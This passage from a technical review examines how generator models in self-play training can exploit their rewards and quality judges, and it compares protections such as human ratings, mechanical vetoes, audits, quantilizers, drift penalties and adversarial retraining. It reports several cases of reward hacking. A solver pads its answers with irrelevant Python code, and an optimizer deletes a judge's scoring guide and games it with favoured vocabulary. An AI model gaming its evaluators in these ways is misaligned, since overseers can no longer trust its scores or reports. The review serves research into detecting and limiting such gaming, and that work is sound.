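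The high starting score may be one reason the judge remained reliable. The generator's prompt already asked for simpler theorems related to the target, so the judge scored them well from the beginning, which left the generator little to gain by exploiting it. Nearly all the later increase in reward came from the solve-rate part. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed judge won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the theorems that make useful steps change as the solver improves.

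### Rewards based on the solver's success

Most related systems reward the generator with a formula and have no judge of problem quality. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) points out that each choice of reward introduces a particular bias.

Two of them also work on formal proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes STP, which starts from pretrained language models and trains the generator to write theorems that the solver can barely prove. Minimo learns to prove theorems from scratch, given only axioms. Rules restrict what its generator can write at each step of a conjecture, and its solver guides a tree search for proofs.

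STP's generator receives theorems that the solver has already proved, while SGS's generator receives theorems the solver hasn't proved. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that training can become unstable as the mix of theorems changes. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own targets, SGS overtook it after about 1 million outputs.

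In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues reward the generator of coding tasks using the solve-rate formula from the multiplication example. *CompassPlay* instead rewards tasks that move the solver's parameters in a useful direction. When applied to coding tasks, with a separate reference set defining that direction, it achieved higher average accuracy than *Absolute Zero* on both coding and maths.

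In Lean, *CompassPlay* had no separate reference set, so it used the solver's proofs of the same theorems that the generator was given as seeds. The generator learned to score well by copying its seeds, again exploiting a formula, with no judge involved. Giving more weight to novel theorems reduced the copying, and the method then proved as many theorems over 150 rounds as a version that rewarded difficulty, using 40% less computing time.

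R-Zero is meant for questions without a known answer, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPICE* that R-Zero's generator gets the highest reward when exactly half of the solver's attempts agree on that answer. For example, it gets the highest reward if four of eight attempts at 17 × 24 give 408 and the others all differ. It gets the same reward if the four matching attempts give 398 instead, and the solver then trains on 398 as the right answer.

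Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero's performance starts to decline after three or four rounds and the accuracy of its majority answers drops from 79% to 63%. The generator's reward doesn't reflect this drop because it depends on whether answers agree, not on whether they are correct.

### Taking questions from documents

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, give the generator a document that the solver can't see. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the document. One model plays both roles, and its reward for writing a question is

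reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = solve rate × (1 − solve rate)

The quantity v is the variance of the solver's results, which peaks at a solve rate of one half. The table compares this reward with Zhao and colleagues' formula.

| Solve rate | 1 − solve rate, except at 0 and 1 | Variance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 2/8 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
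| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The variance reward gives much less to nearly impossible problems, but lucky guesses can still raise it. Many SPICE questions have four options, so a solver that guesses has an expected solve rate of 2/8, and a question with that solve rate earns 0.82.

Liu and colleagues compared four rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 35.8% on a set of maths and general reasoning tests before training. The average rose to 40.7% with Zhao and colleagues' reward, 41.4% with a simple threshold on the solve rate, 43.6% with R-Zero's reward, and 44.9% with the variance reward. The generator's reward doesn't depend on these tests, so they are an outside check.

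The documents also helped, as the model reached 43.9% with them and 40.7% without them in a separate comparison. The questions got harder as training went on. The generator first wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon from a passage on the scale of the solar system. Later it wrote one about how far away a star would have to be for an alien moon to eclipse it exactly. When the researchers tested a fixed solver on questions from successive stages of training, its solve rate fell from 55% to 35%.

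A document gives the generator facts to work from but doesn't guarantee a sound question. SPICE counts a question as valid if its format is correct, so a question whose answer is wrong because the generator misread the document can still pass. The comparisons with other methods also need caution, because on the larger OctoThinker model, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to the decimal on 7 of 11 tests, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

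Other evidence suggests that outside material keeps problems varied. Yu and colleagues had language models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and measured the effective number of distinct kinds. Without examples, GPT-5.5 produced about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. Drawing on a full set of examples raised the number to about 29, more than the 20 in the examples themselves. Bailey and colleagues' targets may have a similar effect, since the version of SGS without them did no better than the baseline.

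### Adding a quality score to open-ended tasks

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both generator and solver. The generator writes general instructions, such as a request to explain or design something, and the solver answers them. No program can check the answers, so a reward model scores them. The solver's reward is the score of its answer. The generator's reward is the negative of the average score for its instruction, so it is higher when the solver does badly.

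In some runs, training degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver, rather than the generator, learned to exploit the reward by answering most instructions in Python code, even where code was plainly no help. Scores from that reward model rose without any improvement on AlpacaEval, a separate test of instruction following.

Their remedy was a quality score. A fixed copy of the original model reads each instruction with its answer and gives a score from 0 to 7, one point for each criterion it meets. Two of the criteria concern the instruction: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the wording is clear and specific. The other five concern the answer. The generator's reward becomes

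reward = average quality score − average reward-model score

Because the formula adds the two parts, a low quality score can't cancel the reward as it does in SGS. Suppose a garbled instruction gets a quality score of 1, and its answers get −5 from the reward model. The instruction earns 1 + 5 = 6, while a sensible instruction with a quality score of 5 and answers that get 0 earns 5.

The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. The original model would win about a third of the time against itself, because ties count separately.

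| Training | From the original model | After reinforcement learning on existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (starting point) |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made almost no difference from the first starting point and a difference of about 3 points from the second. Kuba and colleagues say that with the score, training could continue effectively indefinitely. But these results are only indirect evidence about the instructions, because they measure the solver's answers and another language model decides the winner.

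The published example instructions suggest a gap in the rubric. After 1,000 training steps, the generator produced a request for a working submarine that could reach a depth of 100 metres using the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. The request is clear and specific, so it would probably meet both criteria, but no written answer could provide a working submarine. The solver's answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times sea-level pressure, when it is about 11 times.

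### Replacing the judge with a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid a judge because they expect models to exploit its preferences for length and style. Their generator writes a question together with a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the reward measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is added:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of log(probability without the hint / probability with the hint)

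If each token has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ is log(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.22. If the hint changes nothing, δ is 0. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is hard for the solver and the hint contains information the solver lacks.

But δ measures any change in the solver's answers, including changes that don't improve them. For example, a hint telling the solver to answer in French would make its original English answer very unlikely, whatever the question. The proof that the method works also assumes that answers written with hints are usually better.

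Huang and colleagues anticipated some ways to exploit δ. A hint can shift the solver's answer just by being long, so hints lose 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond 200. A question also loses reward in proportion to the share of the batch that closely resembles it. Although the generator trains to maximise δ, the system discards the half of the question-and-hint pairs with the highest δ before training the solver, partly because those hints may give the answer away.

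This precaution had a modest effect. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average across seven measures was 33.95% before training. One round of training on the lower half of the pairs raised it to 34.96%, compared with 34.65% for all the pairs and 34.04% for the upper half.

After two rounds of G-Zero, Qwen averaged 35.43%, and a Llama model's average had risen from 42.77% to 43.90%. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.59% for Qwen and 40.89% for Llama, although it did better than G-Zero on the two maths tests with Qwen. Programs check six of the seven measures, so this is a better outside check than a test judged entirely by a language model.

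The typical δ rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the generator writing more useful hints for a stronger solver. It could also mean that the generator was getting better at changing answers without improving them. δ alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, just as the judge's high scores in SGS aren't enough to tell whether the theorems were good.

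### Looking for a direct case

| System | What the generator earns reward for | Judge of problem quality | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | Theorems the solver can barely prove | No | Theorems cluster on a few topics |
| Zhao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | A low solve rate above 0 | No | Weakest of four rewards in Liu and colleagues' test |
| R-Zero | Disagreement among the solver's answers | No | More wrong answers treated as correct |
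| Liu and colleagues, SPICE | A solve rate near one half | No | Weaker results without documents |
| Kuba and colleagues, Language Self-Play | Low-scoring answers, plus quality | In one version | Nonsense in some runs without the quality score |
| Huang and colleagues, G-Zero | Hints that change the solver's answer | No | Some hints may reveal answers |
| Bailey and colleagues, SGS | A low solve rate above 0, times the judge's score | Yes | Long "or"-conclusions without the judge |

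None of these studies shows a generator learning to raise its score from a judge of problem quality without improving the problems. The failures they document involve formulas, or solvers that exploit a reward model. Both systems tested with and without a quality judge gave better results with it, though sometimes only slightly.

The closest example of a generator learning through training to exploit its judge may be the trial run in which Bailey and colleagues kept revising their prompt because the generator was writing flawed theorems that the judge didn't mark down enough. They don't report the judge's scores from that trial, so it isn't clear whether training had made those flaws more common or the generator had produced them from the start. In Pourcel and colleagues' puzzle collection, the generator did mislead a labelling model about which skills a puzzle needed, but nobody was training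 that generator, and the labels described the puzzles without rating their quality.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) describes a system where such exploitation could plausibly happen. A judge scores the quality of each question, and the generator is trained partly on those scores, with no reference answer to correct the judge. Unsolvable or contradictory questions should get 1 to 3, and only clear, well-formed and logically sound ones should get 8 to 10. By that standard, the hundredth question asking for the product of two two-digit numbers would still deserve a top score. The judge is also trained, but it is rewarded for putting its scores in a format the system can read, which doesn't make them more accurate.

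The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that judges of problem quality resist exploitation, because few of these systems use such a judge and their results mostly measure the solver's performance. A more direct test would be to save theorems from early and late in a run, match them for judge's score and solve rate, and have mathematicians rate them without knowing which were which. If the late theorems got lower ratings, the judge's score would have become a worse guide to quality during training. Training one fresh solver on the early theorems and another on the late ones would show whether the late theorems were also less useful for training.

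## Limiting the exploitation of judges

No one has documented a trained generator exploiting a judge of problem quality, so no one has directly tested a protection against it. Most of the evidence comes from systems that judge answers, prompts or robot actions, and applies to training problems only by analogy.

### Refreshing the judge with human ratings

Zhang and colleagues, who predicted that a judge would stop being a good guide once a generator trained on its scores, also proposed a remedy they call open-endedness with human feedback. People evaluate the judge's output, the judge trains on their evaluations, and this repeats "as often as necessary". The method is modeled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. New ratings can correct the judge's errors on kinds of problems the generator has only recently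 started to write.

There appears to be no published test of the proposal. The closest experiment concerns answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the following procedure:

1. A small language model writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, picks the better answer in each pair.
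3. A much smaller reward model learns from these choices.
4. The language model trains on the smaller model's scores.

After one round of training, answer quality collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, quality no longer collapsed, but the gains had faded after the third round and some exploitation remained. Training each new reward model on all the choices collected so far, not only the latest, gave the best results. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was safest. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even with a better reward model.

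Restarting is awkward for open-ended learning, because a restarted generator loses whatever it has learned about the solver's current level.

People need to rate problems more often when the generator changes faster. Suppose a flaw starts in one problem in a million and its odds double every round, as in the earlier example. People rate 300 random problems at each check and always recognise the flaw. If they check every 10 rounds, the sample at round 10 has only about a one in four chance of including a flawed problem, and by the next check, at round 20, half of the output is flawed. If they check every three rounds, they will almost certainly have found the flaw by round 15, when it affects 3% of problems.

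The ratings have to cover the generator's own output because, in Mishra and colleagues' study, the models that best matched people's judgments of human-written problems were not the best on generated ones. With 15 ratings per problem, as in their follow-up study, and one minute per rating, 300 problems would take 75 hours of raters' time.

*J-Zero* (2026) avoids this cost by retraining its judge in every round on preference pairs that the loop produces. This may keep the judge adapted to current output, but it adds no new information about what people find interesting.

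Human ratings also introduce human mistakes, such as the probable one about synonyms in Crafter. A newly updated judge could therefore match people perfectly and still be wrong about what would teach the solver.

### Mechanical checks with a veto

A mechanical check is a fixed program that accepts or rejects a problem. If it has a veto, a problem that fails the check is rejected whatever score the judge gives it. *Multi-Agent Evolve*, by contrast, leaves solvability to the judge, so an unsolvable question can get through if the judge wrongly rates it as solvable. Zhang and colleagues used a mechanical check when they generated random kitchen tasks. If a task required the agent to pick up the fridge, a program looked up whether a fridge can be picked up and, since it can't, replaced that part of the task.

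*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a practitioner's report, describes vetoes in commercial use. In the loops it covers, one language model rewrites a prompt for reviewing contracts, legal compliance or code, and a judge helps decide whether to keep the new version.

In an early version that optimized the prompt of a code-quality judge, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's new output, so it filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken prompt. In another case, the optimizer filled every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

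Wahi's later design has three gates:

1. A program rejects edits that are too large, break the output format or tell the model to open files.
2. A language model grades the edits that pass. It can reject an edit, but it can't rescue one that the program has rejected.
3. The system applies the edit, reruns the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimization. Six involved edits that had passed both the program and the language model and failed only on the rerun. One of these edits had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two more edits were rejected even though they followed the optimizer's own instructions, which allowed more examples than the program did. The count also includes the deletion of the scoring guide, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

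The report shows that lightweight checks catch some serious failures, but not how much they improve the result. It doesn't compare results with and without the checks, most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The checks could also miss the vocabulary trick, because the edit was well formed and the judge scored the reasoning.

Mechanical checks use almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first. In one run, the language models' discussion of an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

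The hardest check to write for training problems is the one for duplicates. A check that compares wording misses a problem that repeats 17 × 24 in a new story. One that compares calculations, regardless of the order of the numbers, catches that repeat but still allows 4,095 different products of two-digit numbers. If it ignores the numbers as well, it allows only one such problem and rejects useful practice.

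Solvability checks can also reject good problems. A solver that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem will fail the first eight about two thirds of the time, so a check that rejects any problem the solver fails eight times in a row would discard many that it is just starting to learn.

Under strong selection, a veto has to catch nearly all the flawed problems. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are flawed, the top scorer is worth about −1 without a veto. If the veto catches 90% of the flawed problems, a flawed problem still wins 63% of the time, and the winner is worth about 0.2 on average. If it catches 99%, the average rises to about 2.0.

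### Auditing the judge by results

An audit can measure what a model learns from the problems and ignore opinions about them. There seems to be no established procedure for this, so the following design and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. Every 10 rounds, take 2,000 problems at random from those the judge has recently accepted.
2. Take another 2,000 from the original, untrained generator, with the same mix of solve rates. Otherwise the judge might get credit for a difference in difficulty.
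3. Train one copy of the current solver on each set, for the same number of steps.
4. Test both copies on 4,000 held-out problems that play no part in training or in the judge's prompt.

| Round | Judge's average score | Gain from accepted problems | Gain from original generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 6 points | 3 points | +3 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 4 points | 3 points | +1 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 2 points | 3 points | −1 |

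Under exploitation, the judge's score would rise while the benefit of its choices disappeared. If exactly one of the two copies of the solver is right on 10% of the test problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points. With only 1,000 test problems, the standard error would be about 1 point, too large to distinguish a 1-point difference from zero. Training also varies from run to run, so an audit would need to train several copies of the solver on each set of problems.

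The main Crafter experiment resembles such an audit because Zhang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the judge. The comparison took 20 runs of about 33 hours each on a graphics processor, or 660 hours in total. However, they tested the agents on the same pool of tasks used for training, and that pool was fixed, so no generator could learn to exploit the judge.

An audit is no longer an independent check if its results are used to choose the judge. Suppose 20 equally good judges are each audited with a standard error of 0.5 points. On average, the best result will be about 0.9 points too high by chance. Wahi limits this problem by setting some cases aside at the start and giving the optimizer no information about them. In the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi treats this as evidence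 of real improvement, but there were only 19 held-out cases, so the 10.5-point rise represents just two cases.

Some problems are hard to audit because they only become valuable once the solver has learned other skills. To multiply 347 × 268 by the standard method, a solver has to find three partial products and then add them up. If it can do neither, training on just one of these skills may not improve its accuracy on full multiplications at all, while training on both could raise it by 20 points. Auditing each set of problems separately would make both look useless. Testing every combination of 10 such skills would take 1,024 training runs.

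A longer audit leaves more time for a problem's benefits to appear, but the generator may be producing different problems by the time the audit ends. A short audit can favour the wrong problems, since the harder problems in *SwS* helped only later in training.

### Selecting less strongly

Another protection is to pick at random from the high-scoring options instead of always taking the best. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer" that does this. It draws options from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For training problems, the base distribution could be the output of the original generator.

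The method comes with a guarantee. Restricting the choice to the top tenth can make any one option at most 10 times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow more than tenfold:

expected harm ≤ (average harm under the base distribution) / q

In the running example, suppose exactly 10 of the 1,000 candidates are flawed.

| Pick at random from | Share of flawed problems | Average true value |
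|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1% | 0.0 |
| Top half | 2% | 0.5 |
| Top tenth | 10% | 1.05 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Top 1% | nearly 100% | −1.0 |

A random pick from the top tenth is worth much more than the top scorer, which is worth about −1. If no problems were flawed, though, the top scorer would be worth 2.3 and a random pick from the top tenth only about 1.2, so picking at random would lose almost half the benefit of selection. The best q also depends on how common and how harmful the flaws are, which nobody knows in advance.

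The tenfold limit applies to a single round of selection. If each round's selected problems become the examples for the next, and the generator reproduces their flaws, a flaw could become up to 10 times as common each round, growing from one problem in a million to nearly all of them in six rounds. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution comes from. If half of the base distribution is already flawed, a tenfold limit gives no protection.

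*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one task, a pinball game, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a failure. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the flawed score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

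Choosing from fewer candidates also weakens the selection. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. In that experiment, picking from more than 16 answers made the results worse. In the running example, the best of 16 is worth about 0.9, nearly as much as a random pick from the top tenth of 1,000, and the generator has to write far fewer problems.

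Soft best-of-N makes high-scoring candidates more likely to win without always picking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of hedging reduces exploitation and proposes a method for tuning it. In tests on robot models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and describes the benefit as modest.

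*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the more sceptical prediction that having an AI system optimize less strongly across the board would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That prediction is about AI agents in general, and weaker optimization is better suited to choosing training problems, because a problem from the top tenth may teach nearly as much as the best one.

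### Penalties for drifting

A quantilizer limits how the system picks from the generator's output, whereas a drift penalty limits how far training can change that output. The usual penalty is on KL divergence, but Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail if a few outputs get enormous scores. In the earlier example, an output's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand at a KL divergence of only 0.006.

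*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty on Rényi divergence instead. One version of it is

Rényi divergence = log(sum over outputs of P(x)² / Q(x))

where P is the trained model and Q is the original. Squaring P(x) makes large increases in rare outputs expensive. For the same change, this divergence is about 0.69, more than 100 times the KL divergence. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence prevents the average score from growing without bound, for a class of heavy-tailed scores. Bounded scores already prevent that, so the main benefit is for judges with unbounded ones.

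A more basic problem with both penalties is that open-ended learning requires the generator to change. Suppose three-digit multiplication makes up one problem in a thousand at first, and the generator rightly switches to it entirely once the solver has mastered two-digit products. The KL divergence is then log 1,000, or about 6.9. It would be the same if the generator had switched to elaborate stories about two-digit products that were equally rare at first. Researchers could update the reference model from time to time to let the generator keep developing, but small permitted changes could then add up to a large one.

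*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the generator unchanged but lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates before selection, because a reward model is less reliable on them. Using this method with a judge of interestingness would also penalise novelty, which is part of what the judge should reward.

### Retraining the judge on its failures

Instead of waiting for a generator to find the judge's errors, researchers can look for them first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this for reward models that score answers:

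1. They train an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.
2. They keep the answers on which the two disagree most and pair each with an ordinary answer.
3. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, with the ordinary answer marked as better, and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. They attack the new model and repeat.

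The attack succeeded against three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human evaluators agreed that the attacking answer was the worse of the two in 79% to 100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Language models trained on the new reward model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the benefit. The method used about three times as much computing time as normal training, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

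A judge can still have errors after one attack fails. This attack looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it misses errors that both share. In Zhou's experiments, self-play produced wrong answers that judges from three model families all accepted, so this attack would have missed them.

Two studies from 2026 also support training against attacks. One of them, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that language models trained with the more robust reward models drifted less and wrote answers that another language model preferred. The preference result is weaker evidence, because the model that judged the answers might share the reward models' errors.

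*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an auditor to detect exploitation from a reward model's internal activity while an attacker searches for weaknesses. An auditor trained in one domain also helped in others, but attacks also transferred between domains. An attacker that had learned to exploit a reward model for code became more sycophantic, though it earned no reward for sycophancy.

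Applying this to interesting problems would be harder. Bukharin and colleagues assume that an unusual answer with conflicting scores is probably bad, and human evaluators mostly confirmed this. But a problem that one judge scores high and another scores low might be nonsense, or it might contain a new idea that only one of them detects. People would have to sort these cases before the judge trained on them, or it could learn to give original problems low scores. Each repair could also lead the generator to exploit another of the judge's errors, so the search for failures would have to continue as long as the generator trains.

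### With and without a checkable answer

Where programs can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, mechanical checks should come first and reject invalid, unsolvable and duplicate problems. The judge can then score the rest, preferably with the final selection drawn at random from the higher-scoring problems. Held-out problems make regular audits practical. If the generator writes problems to help solve a list of unsolved targets, as in Bailey and colleagues' method, the number of targets solved gives some of the same information without extra testing, but a comparison run is still needed to isolate the judge's contribution.

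Commit-first judging can protect the solver's reward when no program can check an answer but the judge can solve the problem itself. It doesn't protect the interestingness score, because there is no single right answer for the judge to commit to.

For open-ended tasks such as writing and design, mechanical checks can catch little beyond formatting errors and obvious duplicates. People have to compare the solver's work before and after training for an audit, and confirm what counts as a failure before a judge is retrained on its failures. A panel of model judges is a poor substitute for people because its members can share the same errors. Regular human ratings of the generator's current output are therefore the main protection.

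Drift penalties and weaker selection are most useful here because they slow a flaw's spread even when nobody knows what the flaw is, which gives people more time to find it. If the odds that a problem has the flaw grow by a fifth each round instead of doubling, the flaw takes about 50 rounds instead of 13 to spread from one problem in a million to one in a hundred.
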